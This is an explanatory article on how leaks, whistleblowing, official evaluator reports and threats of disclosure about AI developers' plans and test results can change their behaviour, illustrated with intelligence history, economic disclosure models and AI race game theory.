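# Disclosing an AI developer's private plans or test results to change its behaviour

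## What is disclosed, by whom, and what it is meant to change

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that train the most capable AI models keep much of what they plan and measure private. Sometimes another party discloses part of it, as when an employee gives a memo to a newspaper or a government institute reports how a model behaved in a test. Often the purpose is to change what happens next, for example by delaying a release, tightening a safety rule or bringing in a regulator. The practice is far older than AI. The US government published an intercepted German telegram in 1917 and aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The AI cases are recent and few, and most of the evidence on disclosure as a means of influence comes from states and ordinary businesses.

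Every case has a discloser, a target and an audience. The discloser makes the private information known, whether or not under its own name. The target is the party whose plans or test results are disclosed. The audience is whoever must believe the information for the disclosure to have any effect, such as regulators, customers, investors, allies, voters or rival firms. One party can play several of these roles. For example, a regulator is an audience when an employee brings it documents and a discloser when it publishes them. Disclosers nearly always release only part of what they hold, chosen for its effect.

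### What a developer keeps private, and who else holds it

The private material that matters most here consists of release dates, plans for training new models, the internal thresholds at which a company would add safeguards or stop, incident records, and the results of evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers often run these tests before release and publish only part of what they find.

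*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much developers disclose, gave an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The companies were most opaque about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. They tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but with limited detail on method, so outsiders can't easily check the results. Companies can also be late in publishing documents they have promised. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Google published its technical documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter.

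Staff hold most of this information, but outside testers also hold some. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own and has tested some models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's main office for overseeing the most capable models, tests them but has no direct power to regulate them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks.

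These bodies have considerable access. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that all five major US developers had agreed by May 2026 to give CAISI access before release. CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

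In 2026 the group receiving disclosures grew to include intelligence services and some customers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities and gives the director of the National Security Agency the final say on which models meet the threshold. Under the order, the government asks participating developers to let it have those models for up to 30 days before their first release to "trusted partners", which include firms that run critical infrastructure.

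Much of what the US government learns this way stays within the government. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The government's voluntary framework for testing models was complete in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. Leaks are probably more likely now that more people hold test results and one official channel for releasing them has closed. Because more people hold the results, a developer also has more suspects when something leaks.

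### Forms of release

In an official release, the discloser publishes the information under its own name and stakes its reputation on it. Outside evaluators do this when they publish a report on a model, and the US and British governments did it in 2021 and 2022 when they published intelligence on Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine.

Leaks are harder to define. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, a study of leaks from the US government, found no settled definition. He used the word to mean that an insider gives confidential information to a journalist, outside any formal process, and expects to remain anonymous. This ranges from what Pozen calls a plant, where the president tells an aide to pass on a secret, to a junior employee copying files that he or she was not authorized to see. Most cases fall somewhere between, and Pozen coined the word "pleak" for them. For example, a senior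 official talks to a reporter about her own field without having her remarks cleared, and nobody objects much. Pozen places a disclosure on this scale by asking how close the speaker is to the president, how well the disclosure fits what the president wants, and whether the president would accept that person disclosing it in that way. The same questions fit a company fairly well if the chief executive takes the president's place, although Pozen claims only that some of his arguments may carry over to other institutions.

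The term "leak" therefore covers both releases that an organisation did not authorise and releases that it authorised but does not acknowledge. Readers usually cannot tell which kind they are reading, and Pozen argues that this uncertainty is useful to those in charge. By his count, federal prosecutors had brought roughly a dozen cases over leaks to the media in 96 years. If they punished every unauthorised leaker, he argues, the public would come to assume that any anonymous story came from the White House, and planted stories would lose their effect. Similarly, an anonymous report that an unreleased model is alarmingly powerful may come from a worried engineer or from the developer's marketing department.

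Whistleblowing overlaps with leaking, but whistleblowers aim to report conduct they believe is unlawful or dangerous. They often go to a regulator or legislature instead of the press, they may give their names, and the law may protect them. An employee who tells a reporter next month's release date is leaking but not whistleblowing. When files are stolen, the person who discloses them is usually an outsider, and the audience has to ask whether the documents are real and whether the thief has changed them.

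A party that holds damaging evidence can also show it to the target alone. Riemer and Sobelman (2019) consider this private confrontation weak in *Coercive Disclosure*, which analyses how Israel publishes intelligence to pressure its adversaries. They argue that a target can easily defy a private message, whereas publication engages several audiences at once and draws attention that the target cannot easily dismiss. But a private approach exposes less of the source and lets the target change course without seeming to give in. Going public can also narrow the discloser's own political and diplomatic options, as Nilsson (2025) notes in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, a study for a NATO-accredited research centre. Testing before release is the mildest form of private confrontation. CAISI, for example, describes its agreements with developers as a way of driving voluntary improvements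 to their products.

### Three routes to changed behaviour

A disclosure can change behaviour in three ways. The developer may drop a plan, because the plan depended on secrecy or because the developer fears the consequences of exposure. Third parties may penalise the developer. Rivals may revise their own plans.

One of Riemer and Sobelman's cases shows that the routes can have different results within a single episode. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed the UN General Assembly a map of Beirut with three sites where, he said, the armed group Hizballah was turning ordinary rockets into precision missiles. Hizballah emptied the sites within days and had to look for new ones, according to a senior official in Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. The project continued because, unlike the sites, it did not depend on secrecy. Israel also wanted other states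 to press Iran and Hizballah to give up the project, but had limited success. In their later article on the theory, *Coercive Disclosure*, Riemer and Sobelman (2023) conclude that such disclosure can fail, or succeed only in part, against a determined opponent or one that can withstand public and international pressure.

Few of an AI developer's plans depend on secrecy. A training run works just as well when outsiders know about it. Exposure does take away commercial surprise and the ability to promise one thing in public while planning another, such as promising to run a test while planning to skip it. Otherwise, a developer will change course mainly because it fears that regulators, customers and investors will penalise it, and the strength of that fear depends on how severely they could do so.

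Rivals can respond to a disclosure even if the target does nothing, and the discloser has little control over how they do. News that one company will release a model in the spring may hurry a competitor into releasing its own. News that the model failed a safety test may reassure the competitor that it has time, or may tempt it to press its advantage. A disclosure meant to encourage caution can therefore lead to a race. That would be a backfire, meaning a disclosure that moves the target or the audience away from what the discloser wanted, or does the discloser more harm than good.

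Not every disclosure is meant to change what the target does next, so judging whether one worked requires knowing its purpose. Nilsson lists five reasons governments publish intelligence: to deter the adversary, to shape how people understand events, to assign responsibility for a hostile act, to keep allies united and to support the government's own statements. The disclosures about Ukraine did not stop the invasion, but on Nilsson's reading they helped to unite Western governments once it began.

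### Revealing a plan and revealing a test result

A developer can change a plan after it is disclosed. Suppose a leaked memo shows that a developer intends to release a model in March without finishing its safety tests, and the company then finishes the tests and releases the model in May. The memo may have been accurate and the leak may have caused the change, but the story now looks wrong to outsiders, and the company can say it never had such a plan.

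The warnings about Ukraine illustrate the same point with the opposite outcome. US officials spoke of up to 175,000 troops and later of an attack in late February 2022, but decision-makers in several European countries and in Ukraine remained sceptical. The invasion proved the warnings right, but it also showed that they had not deterred Russia. If the Russian government had called off the attack, the sceptics could have claimed that it had never planned one.

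An article in War on the Rocks argues for exposing a plan before the target carries it out, because afterwards the target has put out its own version of events and the facts are harder to establish. But early exposure also gives the target more time to change the plan, which can make the discloser look mistaken.

A test result describes something that has already happened, and other people can check it by running the test again, which they can't do with an abandoned plan. Doing so requires the same version of the model, the same safeguards, and similar instructions and tools. Before release, only the developer and a few evaluators have all of these. If the developer retrains the model or adds a filter, an honest rerun may give a different result, leaving the public with two correct results that seem to contradict each other. If the developer has kept the earlier version, someone with access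 to it can still check the original result.

### Grounds for belief and ways of discrediting

Audiences credit a revelation on four main grounds: raw evidence, independent confirmation, an admission by the target, and the discloser's record.

Raw evidence lets the audience judge for itself, but it often reveals how the discloser obtained it. This conflict is known as the disclosure dilemma. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, writing for Good Authority about events of 2019, compared two American accusations. The Defense Intelligence Agency asserted that Russia had carried out nuclear tests but released no evidence, and the Russian foreign ministry dismissed the claim as a "crude provocation". In the case against Iran, the US military released a surveillance video that appeared to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine from a tanker. Even some allies doubted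 it, because the footage could be interpreted in more than one way and nothing else backed it up. Raw evidence therefore helps only as far as the audience can interpret it, and a transcript of a model misbehaving in a test may be as ambiguous as that video.

Independent sources can supply evidence that the discloser withholds. In Nilsson's account, commercial satellite images supported the American warnings about Ukraine, and the open-source investigators of Bellingcat reconstructed much of the Russian operation to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. An admission by the target is even stronger evidence, because the target has good reason to deny the claim. AI developers make some limited admissions. Transformer reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish alongside their models have listed vulnerabilities found by UK AISI, which leaves little room to dispute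 that those vulnerabilities existed. The discloser's record also affects its credibility. In Nilsson's judgement, the false American claims of 2003 about Iraqi weapons damaged the credibility of US intelligence for decades.

People usually discredit a revelation by attacking these same grounds. Denial is the simplest method, and a target can offer many versions of it. After the Skripal poisoning, the British Foreign Office counted at least 24 different explanations from Russia. Critics can also question the discloser's motive without disputing the facts. When the Reagan administration published aerial photographs of Soviet military sites in Latin America in the 1980s without saying where and how it had taken them, Democrats accused it of declassifying selectively for political ends. Test results are especially open to attacks on method. If an evaluator tested a model with its safeguards switched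 off, the developer can fairly reply that no customer will ever use the model in that state, though the result may still show what a thief or a successful hacker could do with it.

The remaining claim, that a leaked document is forged, is sometimes true. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) traced one case. In October 2016 David Satter, an American journalist and critic of the Russian government, entered his password on a fake Google page, and somebody stole his emails. Two weeks later CyberBerkut, a self-described group of pro-Russian hackers, posted several of his documents online. Most showed no sign of tampering, but forgers had heavily altered his report on an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster that the US government funds. They had cut references to Radio Liberty and lengthened the list of articles from 14 to 24, so that a single broadcaster's programme looked like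 a secret scheme to pay Russian journalists and anti-corruption activists. Nearly all the added articles had really been published, which made the forgery harder to spot. Russian state media then reported the document as proof of a CIA-backed plot.

Citizen Lab could expose the changes because Satter handed over his originals for comparison. CyberBerkut had posted only images of the pages, without the hidden data that might have shown edits. An AI developer in Satter's position might have to show the true version of a page to prove that the leaked one was false, and so reveal whatever else the page contained. Altered leaks also help targets whose documents are genuine, because once audiences know that forgers mix false pages with real ones, the target of any leak can plausibly say that some of it is fake.

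### The problem of proof

A change that follows a disclosure may not have been caused by it. Nilsson points out that when deterrence succeeds, usually nothing happens, that outsiders rarely see how the adversary reached its decision, and that the cases which become public are more often failures. The record for states may therefore understate how often disclosure works. For companies, the record could easily overstate it, because everyone can see a postponed release and whoever complained beforehand can claim the credit.

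When a change closely follows a disclosure, the timing is some evidence that the disclosure caused it, but weaker evidence than it seems. Hizballah's departure within days of Netanyahu's speech looks like a reaction to it, yet the account of that departure comes from an official on the side that made the disclosure. With AI test results, there is also the problem that the developer normally knew the result before anyone leaked it. If a developer postpones a model a week after a newspaper prints a worrying result, the story may have caused the delay. Equally, the result may have alarmed the company's managers at the same time as the leaker, and they would have delayed the model anyway. Internal records showing when the company made the decision could help distinguish these explanations. A comparison with similar developers whom nobody exposed could also help, though less reliably.

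## Formal models of selective disclosure and belief

Economists have studied selective disclosure mainly through sellers, who know more about their goods than buyers do and choose how much to reveal. The economists' models also apply to leaks and test reports, except that a seller wants its product to look good, while someone who discloses an AI developer's private results often wants the developer to look bad. In both cases, the audience has to infer what the discloser left out and why.

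### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box. He can't lie about the number, because buyers can count the apples afterwards, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

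The same reasoning can apply step by step across a whole market, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five AI developers have taken the same safety test and scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Customers know the five scores but not which developer got which. If all five stay silent, customers treat each as if it had scored the average, 50, so the developers with 75 and 100 gain by publishing. The three still silent now average 25, so the one with 50 publishes. The last two average 12.5, so the one with 25 publishes as well, and customers then know that the remaining developer scored 0.

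Grossman's proof relies on a seller always being able to reveal its product's exact quality and receive the price for that quality. If the seller of a good product and the seller of a bad one made the same vague statement, buyers would pay a price between the two products' values, so the seller of the good product would earn more by being exact. The argument holds even for a monopolist that buyers have never dealt with.

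In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has data about a product and can report or conceal each piece, but can't misreport it. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by acting differently, the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom had to set aside another possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman therefore makes only empty ones. He thought this unreasonable because the buyer would be ignoring precise, useful information. By the same reasoning, it would be unreasonable for the public to dismiss every leak on principle.

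Unravelling needs strict conditions. Disclosure and checking must cost nothing, and lying must be impossible. The audience must know that the sender has the information, and know which results the sender would want to show. It must also be as sceptical as Grossman's buyers, an assumption economists have tested in laboratories. Milgrom's version even requires that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know", a requirement he acknowledged is extreme.

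Under these conditions, a developer's silence about its own tests is evidence that the model did badly. A hostile discloser with the same results would have published anything damaging, so its silence is evidence that the model did well.

### Uncertainty about what the discloser holds

Company managers often withhold information without investors assuming the worst. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why they withhold even information that would change the share price but not future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information to disclose.

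The five test scores show how this stops the unravelling. Suppose each score is equally likely, but a developer has only an even chance of having run the test at all, and an untested developer can't prove that it is untested. Suppose also that developers with 50 or more publish, while those with 0 or 25 hide. The silent group then contains all the untested developers, who make up half the total and average 50, together with those hiding a 0 or a 25, who each make up a tenth. Its average is

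(0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 25) / 0.7 = 39.

A developer with a test result of 25 does better by withholding it, because observers can't tell that developer from untested ones and treat it as if its result were 39. Publishing is better for a developer with a result of 50. Neither gains by switching, so the bad results stay hidden.

Outside news can prompt further disclosure. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who learn bad news independently. If managers then release information showing that things aren't as bad as investors feared, they also reveal that they had been withholding it. In the example, a damaging story about the industry might cut customers' estimate of silent developers from 39 to 20. The developer with 25 would then publish its score. A leak can therefore lead a developer to publish results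 the leaker never had, because it makes silence more damaging to the developer.

### Assertions without evidence

Many leaks contain no evidence that the audience can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and whose statements the receiver can't verify. In equilibrium, the sender conveys only a rough range, not an exact value. The closer the two parties' interests are, the more information the sender conveys.

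For example, suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants restrictions that match the danger. An employee knows the true value but wants restrictions 0.1 stricter than the regulator would choose. If she gave an exact figure, she would be tempted to add 0.1. The regulator would expect this and subtract 0.1, so she would add more. Exact figures therefore stop being informative, but she can still usefully say that the danger is "low" or "high".

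If "low" covers everything below 0.3, the regulator responds to it by setting restrictions at the average of that range, 0.15, and responds to "high" by setting them at 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the employee is indifferent between the two messages because she wants restrictions of 0.4, midway between the two responses. Below 0.3 she prefers to say "low" and above it she prefers to say "high", so the regulator can believe her. If she wanted restrictions at least 0.25 stricter than the regulator does, nothing she said would be informative. The same is true of an opponent who wants the greatest possible alarm whatever the truth. When the Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of nuclear tests and released no evidence, its audience also had only an assertion to judge.

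Someone who can't prove a claim can sometimes stake money or reputation on it. Grossman gives the example of a lawyer who can't cheaply prove his skill but can offer to charge $10,000 if he wins and $1,000 if he loses. A named employee who predicts that her company will skip a safety test stakes her reputation in a similar way. However, Grossman assumes that the buyer can't affect the outcome that determines the payment, whereas a developer can run the test and make the employee look wrong.

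### A hostile discloser with ten test results

Suppose a hostile discloser has the results of ten tests on an unreleased model. A safe model fails each test independently with probability 0.1, and an unsafe model with probability 0.4. Readers initially think the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The discloser publishes one genuine failure, which readers can check.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is simple when the starting odds are even. Take the chance of seeing the evidence if the model is unsafe, and divide it by the sum of that chance and the chance of seeing the evidence if the model is safe. A reader who assumes that the published test was picked at random calculates the probability of "unsafe" as

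0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80.

Another reader knows that the discloser has ten results and publishes one failure whenever it has any. All she learns is that the model failed at least one test. A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9^10 = 0.349, so it fails at least one with probability 0.651. An unsafe model passes all ten with probability 0.6^10 = 0.006, so it fails at least one with probability 0.994. Her answer is

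0.994 / (0.994 + 0.651) = 0.60.

Both readers saw the same real failure. The second is less alarmed because she knows that the discloser would also have found something to publish for about two in three safe models.

Now suppose the discloser publishes nothing. If readers know that it holds all ten results, they conclude that the model passed every test, and the probability of "unsafe" falls to

0.006 / (0.006 + 0.349) = 0.02.

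If there was only an even chance that the discloser held any results, its silence means much less. With an unsafe model, the chance of silence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.006 = 0.503. With a safe model it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.349 = 0.674. The probability of "unsafe" is then

0.503 / (0.503 + 0.674) = 0.43,

only slightly below the starting point of 0.50. This is Dye's problem again, with a hostile discloser in place of the manager. The doubt affects only how readers interpret silence. Once the discloser publishes a failure it has shown that it holds results, and the answer is 0.60 as before.

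The figure of 0.60 also depends on the discloser publishing only one failure, however many it has, perhaps because a newspaper has no room for more. Milgrom analysed a similar case, in which the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman reports his most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those he reported.

If the discloser could publish as many failures as it liked, it would publish them all, so a reader who saw only one could infer that the model passed the other nine tests. A safe model produces exactly one failure with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 = 0.387, and an unsafe one with probability 10 × 0.4 × 0.6^9 = 0.040. The probability of "unsafe" would then be 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.387), or about 0.09, so the leak would be evidence that the model is safe. A reader who sees one alarming result should therefore ask how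 many tests there were and why the discloser published only one result.

### What competing parties add

The developer usually holds the same ten results and wants readers to see the passes. If it publishes the passes and the discloser publishes the failures, readers see all ten results and don't have to work out what either side is hiding. They would then give "unsafe" a probability of 0.09 if one of the ten tests failed, 0.79 if three failed and 0.96 if four failed.

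Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition between the parties supplying information helps a decision-maker. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what information exists and what each party wants may not need competition, because scepticism alone can be enough to bring out all the information. Competition generally isn't enough by itself for a decision-maker who lacks that sophistication or knowledge. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication. Such competition could therefore help newspaper readers, who rarely know how many tests a developer ran.

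According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of Milgrom and Roberts's model, the condition for full revelation is that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is. Rivalry alone doesn't guarantee this. Two developers competing for customers may both prefer that regulators not learn about a weakness their models share. A government testing office might also agree with a developer that a dangerous cyber capability should stay secret. In these cases, an outsider who wants the result known may have no evidence of it.

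A competing disclosure can also come too late. If the failure appears on Monday and the nine passes appear a month later, a regulator or a customer may already have acted on the 0.80 figure.

### Threatening to disclose

Coercive disclosure includes threats to publish as well as publication. A threat can be more useful to the discloser than carrying it out, because the target can still avoid the harm by complying.

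Suppose publication would cost a developer $100 million in lost business, and postponing a release would cost it $30 million. The discloser wants the postponement and gains nothing from the damage. If the discloser publishes straight away, the developer loses the $100 million whatever it does next and may as well release the model on time. If the discloser instead threatens to publish unless the release is postponed, the developer can avoid the $100 million loss by postponing, which costs it $30 million.

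The developer's decision depends as much on whether it believes the promise of silence as on whether it believes the threat to publish. Let p be the probability that the material becomes public if the developer refuses, and q the probability that it becomes public even if the developer complies. Complying saves the developer (p − q) × $100 million on average, so it is worth the $30 million cost only if p exceeds q by more than 0.3. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.1, the developer should comply. If q is 0.6 instead, it should refuse, even though the threat is just as credible.

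A discloser that threatens to publish loses this leverage once it publishes, because the developer can no longer prevent publication by complying. The discloser keeps some leverage if it holds back further material, but not much if it has already published the most damaging part. Before publication, the developer may also fear that the discloser has more material than it really has, and publishing can end that uncertainty. A published result can still change the developer's behaviour if a regulator or customers respond to it. A regulator that blocks a release until the developer fixes a fault has its own leverage, but it may not demand what the discloser wanted.

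A promise of silence is hard to make credible because the discloser can hand over a file and keep a copy. The promise is more believable when the discloser would lose something by breaking it. An evaluator that wants to test the developer's next model would lose its access, and an intelligence service would expose its source. But anything that gives the discloser a reason not to publish also makes its original threat to publish less believable. A reputation for following through, which anonymous leakers lack, can support both the promise and the threat, because the discloser would damage it by publishing after the target complies or by staying silent after the target refuses.

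A discloser also cannot promise that others will stay silent. Suppose it would keep its own word, but fifteen other people hold the same results and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of leaking them. The probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 0.79. Even if refusal made publication certain, complying would save the developer only about $21 million on average, less than the cost of the postponement. Private threats therefore become less effective as more employees, evaluators and government offices gain access to test results.

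Deals for silence also mislead the public. Suppose readers in the ten-test example know the discloser holds all the results, but think there is an even chance that the developer has paid it to stay silent. The arithmetic is the same as when there was an even chance that the discloser held nothing, so if it stays silent, readers put the probability that the model is unsafe at 0.43 instead of 0.02. If developers with unsafe models are more willing to pay, the probability is higher.

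### What the leaker's motives allow the public to infer

*National Security Whistleblower Reform is a Sticky Wicket* (Joseph, Poznansky and Spaniel, 2019) begins with the July 2019 telephone call in which President Trump asked Ukraine's new president for "a favor". A whistleblower had complained about the call. The White House published a record of it the day before the article appeared, so people could judge Trump's words whatever they thought of the whistleblower. The public seldom has that much evidence in national-security cases. In "Shooting the Messenger", the same three political scientists formally model national-security whistleblowing when the public lacks such evidence. In their model, the leaker's known motives limit what the public can infer from a leak.

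A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the general point, though it does not reproduce their model.

Suppose a secret programme is equally likely to be abusive or acceptable, and an official tells the press, without proof, that it is abusive. A conscientious official would say this only if it were true, while an opponent of the programme would say it either way. If the public thinks there is a probability h that the official is an opponent, it should put the probability of abuse at 1 / (1 + h), which is 0.83 when h is 0.2 and 0.67 when h is 0.5. If the public is sure that the official is an opponent, the probability stays at 0.50, even if the accusation is true.

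Punishment affects how believable a leak is by changing who comes forward. Suppose half of potential leakers are conscientious and half are opponents. If a harsh penalty deters three-quarters of the conscientious ones but none of the opponents, the probability of abuse given a leak falls from 0.67 to 0.56. If it deters three-quarters of the opponents but none of the conscientious ones, the probability rises to 0.83. Stronger protection for leakers could likewise make leaks more or less believable, depending on which group it encourages more.

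American law doesn't distinguish conscientious leakers from others. Thoelecke (2026), in *The Public Interest Defense*, points out that motive is irrelevant under the Espionage Act, so Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency in 2013, cannot argue in court that his disclosures benefited the public. Thoelecke proposes a narrow defence for people who responsibly disclose government wrongdoing. If courts could distinguish these people from other leakers, the defence would mainly encourage conscientious officials to come forward, and the public would have more reason to believe those who did.

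The same reasoning applies to an AI company's staff. An employee whose shares will lose value if people believe her warning has little reason to invent one, whereas a rival's employee has an obvious reason. Motive matters less when the public can check the evidence, but it still matters. In the ten-test example, the failure was genuine, but the discloser's hostility determined which result readers saw.

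### Where the assumptions fail for AI test results

Outsiders usually can't rerun a test on an unreleased model, so they must take a published result partly on trust. They may be able to confirm that a leaked document is real, but not that the test was sound. Grossman recognised a similar difficulty with a doctor who can't explain his work on ulcers to a patient without giving him years of medical training. A regulator without specialist staff may likewise be unable to judge a report on a model's ability to break into computer networks.

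The ten-test example also assumes that everyone agrees how often a safe model fails. In practice, developers and their critics dispute this, because results depend on the instructions, tools and safeguards used. If the developer persuades readers that the tests are so harsh that even a safe model fails each one with probability 0.3, a safe model will fail at least one of ten with probability 0.97. After the published failure, the probability that the model is unsafe is then only 0.51. The developer can weaken the disclosure in this way without denying the result or showing that anyone acted dishonestly.

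Readers rarely know how many tests were run, either. Evaluators can run the same task many times with small changes, and a discloser with fifty independent results would almost certainly find a failure even in a safe model. One published failure would then leave the probability that the model is unsafe at 0.50. Milgrom suggested treating the amount of data as unknown and impossible to verify, but did not explore that version of his model.

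AI tests are also usually not independent. A model that fails one test of deception may well fail a similar one. In the extreme case, where all ten tests measure the same thing and always give the same result, it makes no difference which one the evaluator publishes, and a published failure returns the probability of "unsafe" to 0.80. How far readers should discount a selected result therefore depends on how much the tests overlap, which the evaluator can judge better than they can.

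AI developers also have several audiences, which may disagree about what counts as good news, whereas Grossman's buyers all want more apples. A high score on a hacking test may worry a regulator and impress an investor. If the developer discloses nothing, the regulator might suspect a high score and the investor a low one, but neither can simply assume that the developer is hiding the result it would like least.

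The basic models also leave out the harm that disclosure can do. A detailed account of how testers defeated an AI system's safeguards could help others do the same, and could reveal commercial secrets or identify the leaker. An honest developer or discloser may withhold details for these reasons, which gives a dishonest one an excuse to withhold them too.

Developers could remove some of this uncertainty by announcing their tests in advance and promising to publish every result. Readers would then know which results the developer should have, so a missing one would look suspicious. An outside evaluator with access to the full test records could check that none was missing. That would come close to the check on "I have reported everything I know" that Milgrom's model requires, although it would not settle disputes about whether the tests were good.

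## Formal models of what rivals do when capabilities are revealed

Models of selective disclosure describe what an audience should believe. When the audience is a rival developer, how it acts on that belief matters just as much. A company that learns how capable a competitor's unreleased model is may decide that it has time to be careful, or that it has to hurry. Several game-theoretic models of this choice reach different conclusions about whether openness makes a race safer.

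### The curse of too much information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, while a success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others. The number e, called enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

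The danger depends on what the teams know when they choose how much safety to keep. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too. If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to the maximum of 1. With any more safety than that, the second team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake. Even a very capable leader is therefore reckless when the race is close.

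For two teams with e at 1 and μ at 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows either team's capability, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information". But with e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is higher when capabilities are private (78 per cent) than when they are public (67 per cent). They suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when capability and enmity are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They also warned that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

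### Decisiveness

In that model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it. Their players are two states developing a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. State i has capability x_i and chooses safety s_i, which leaves it with performance k_i = x_i − s_i. Its chance of winning is

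e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)).

The parameter m measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

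Each state wants to maximise

s_i × (chance that i wins) + (1 − η) × s_j × (chance that j wins),

where η is enmity again. Decisiveness matters because it sets the reward for cutting corners. Suppose two states are level and one of them reduces its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52 per cent if m is 1, but to 88 per cent if m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that more decisive races are more dangerous when capabilities are unknown or private, unless the risk is zero. For public capabilities they prove only that the risk is higher when m is extremely large than when it is close to zero.

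### Close rivals and distant rivals

When capabilities are revealed in this model, states that find they are far apart in capability compete less, but those that find they are close cut safety to try to win. Solving the equations for a decisive race (m = 20, enmity = 0.9) shows how large this difference can be.

| Publicly known gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
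|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 50% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 90% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 95% | 4% |

It is mainly the leader that relaxes, while the laggard's safety stays very low, and the risk falls only because the laggard seldom wins. This depends on the basic model's assumption that only the winner uses the technology. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser run dangerous tests too, both sides chose less safety, because part of the benefit of being careful then went to the rival. In the version where nobody knows any capabilities, safety falls to 55 per cent of its earlier level if both sides' tests matter equally and enmity is 0.9. AI developers that are behind still release models, so a large, well-known gap between them is less reassuring than the table suggests. People who fell behind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*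 (2026) also tended to take more risks.

Whether publicity is better than secrecy overall depends on how often rivals turn out to be close and how strongly they react. In the main simulation, with enmity (η) at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is less risky than private information when the decisiveness of the race (m) is below 6, and more risky when it is above 6. Two states that know they are level each choose a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1. Their safety level therefore rises quickly as the race becomes less decisive, from 0.11 at m = 20 to 0.37 at m = 6 and 1, or full safety, at m = 2. States that can't see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly.

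The words "more risky" overstate the case against openness. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent at these settings, whether capabilities are private or public. So the benefit of secrecy in a decisive race depends on the other settings as well as on m.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, since developers then know what extra effort will achieve. New AI models usually build on earlier ones. But several companies sell competing models at the same time, and one that is slightly behind can still sell well, which suggests a lower m. Developers also act on what they believe m to be, so one that thinks the next release will decide everything will cut corners even if that belief is wrong.

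### The historical examples

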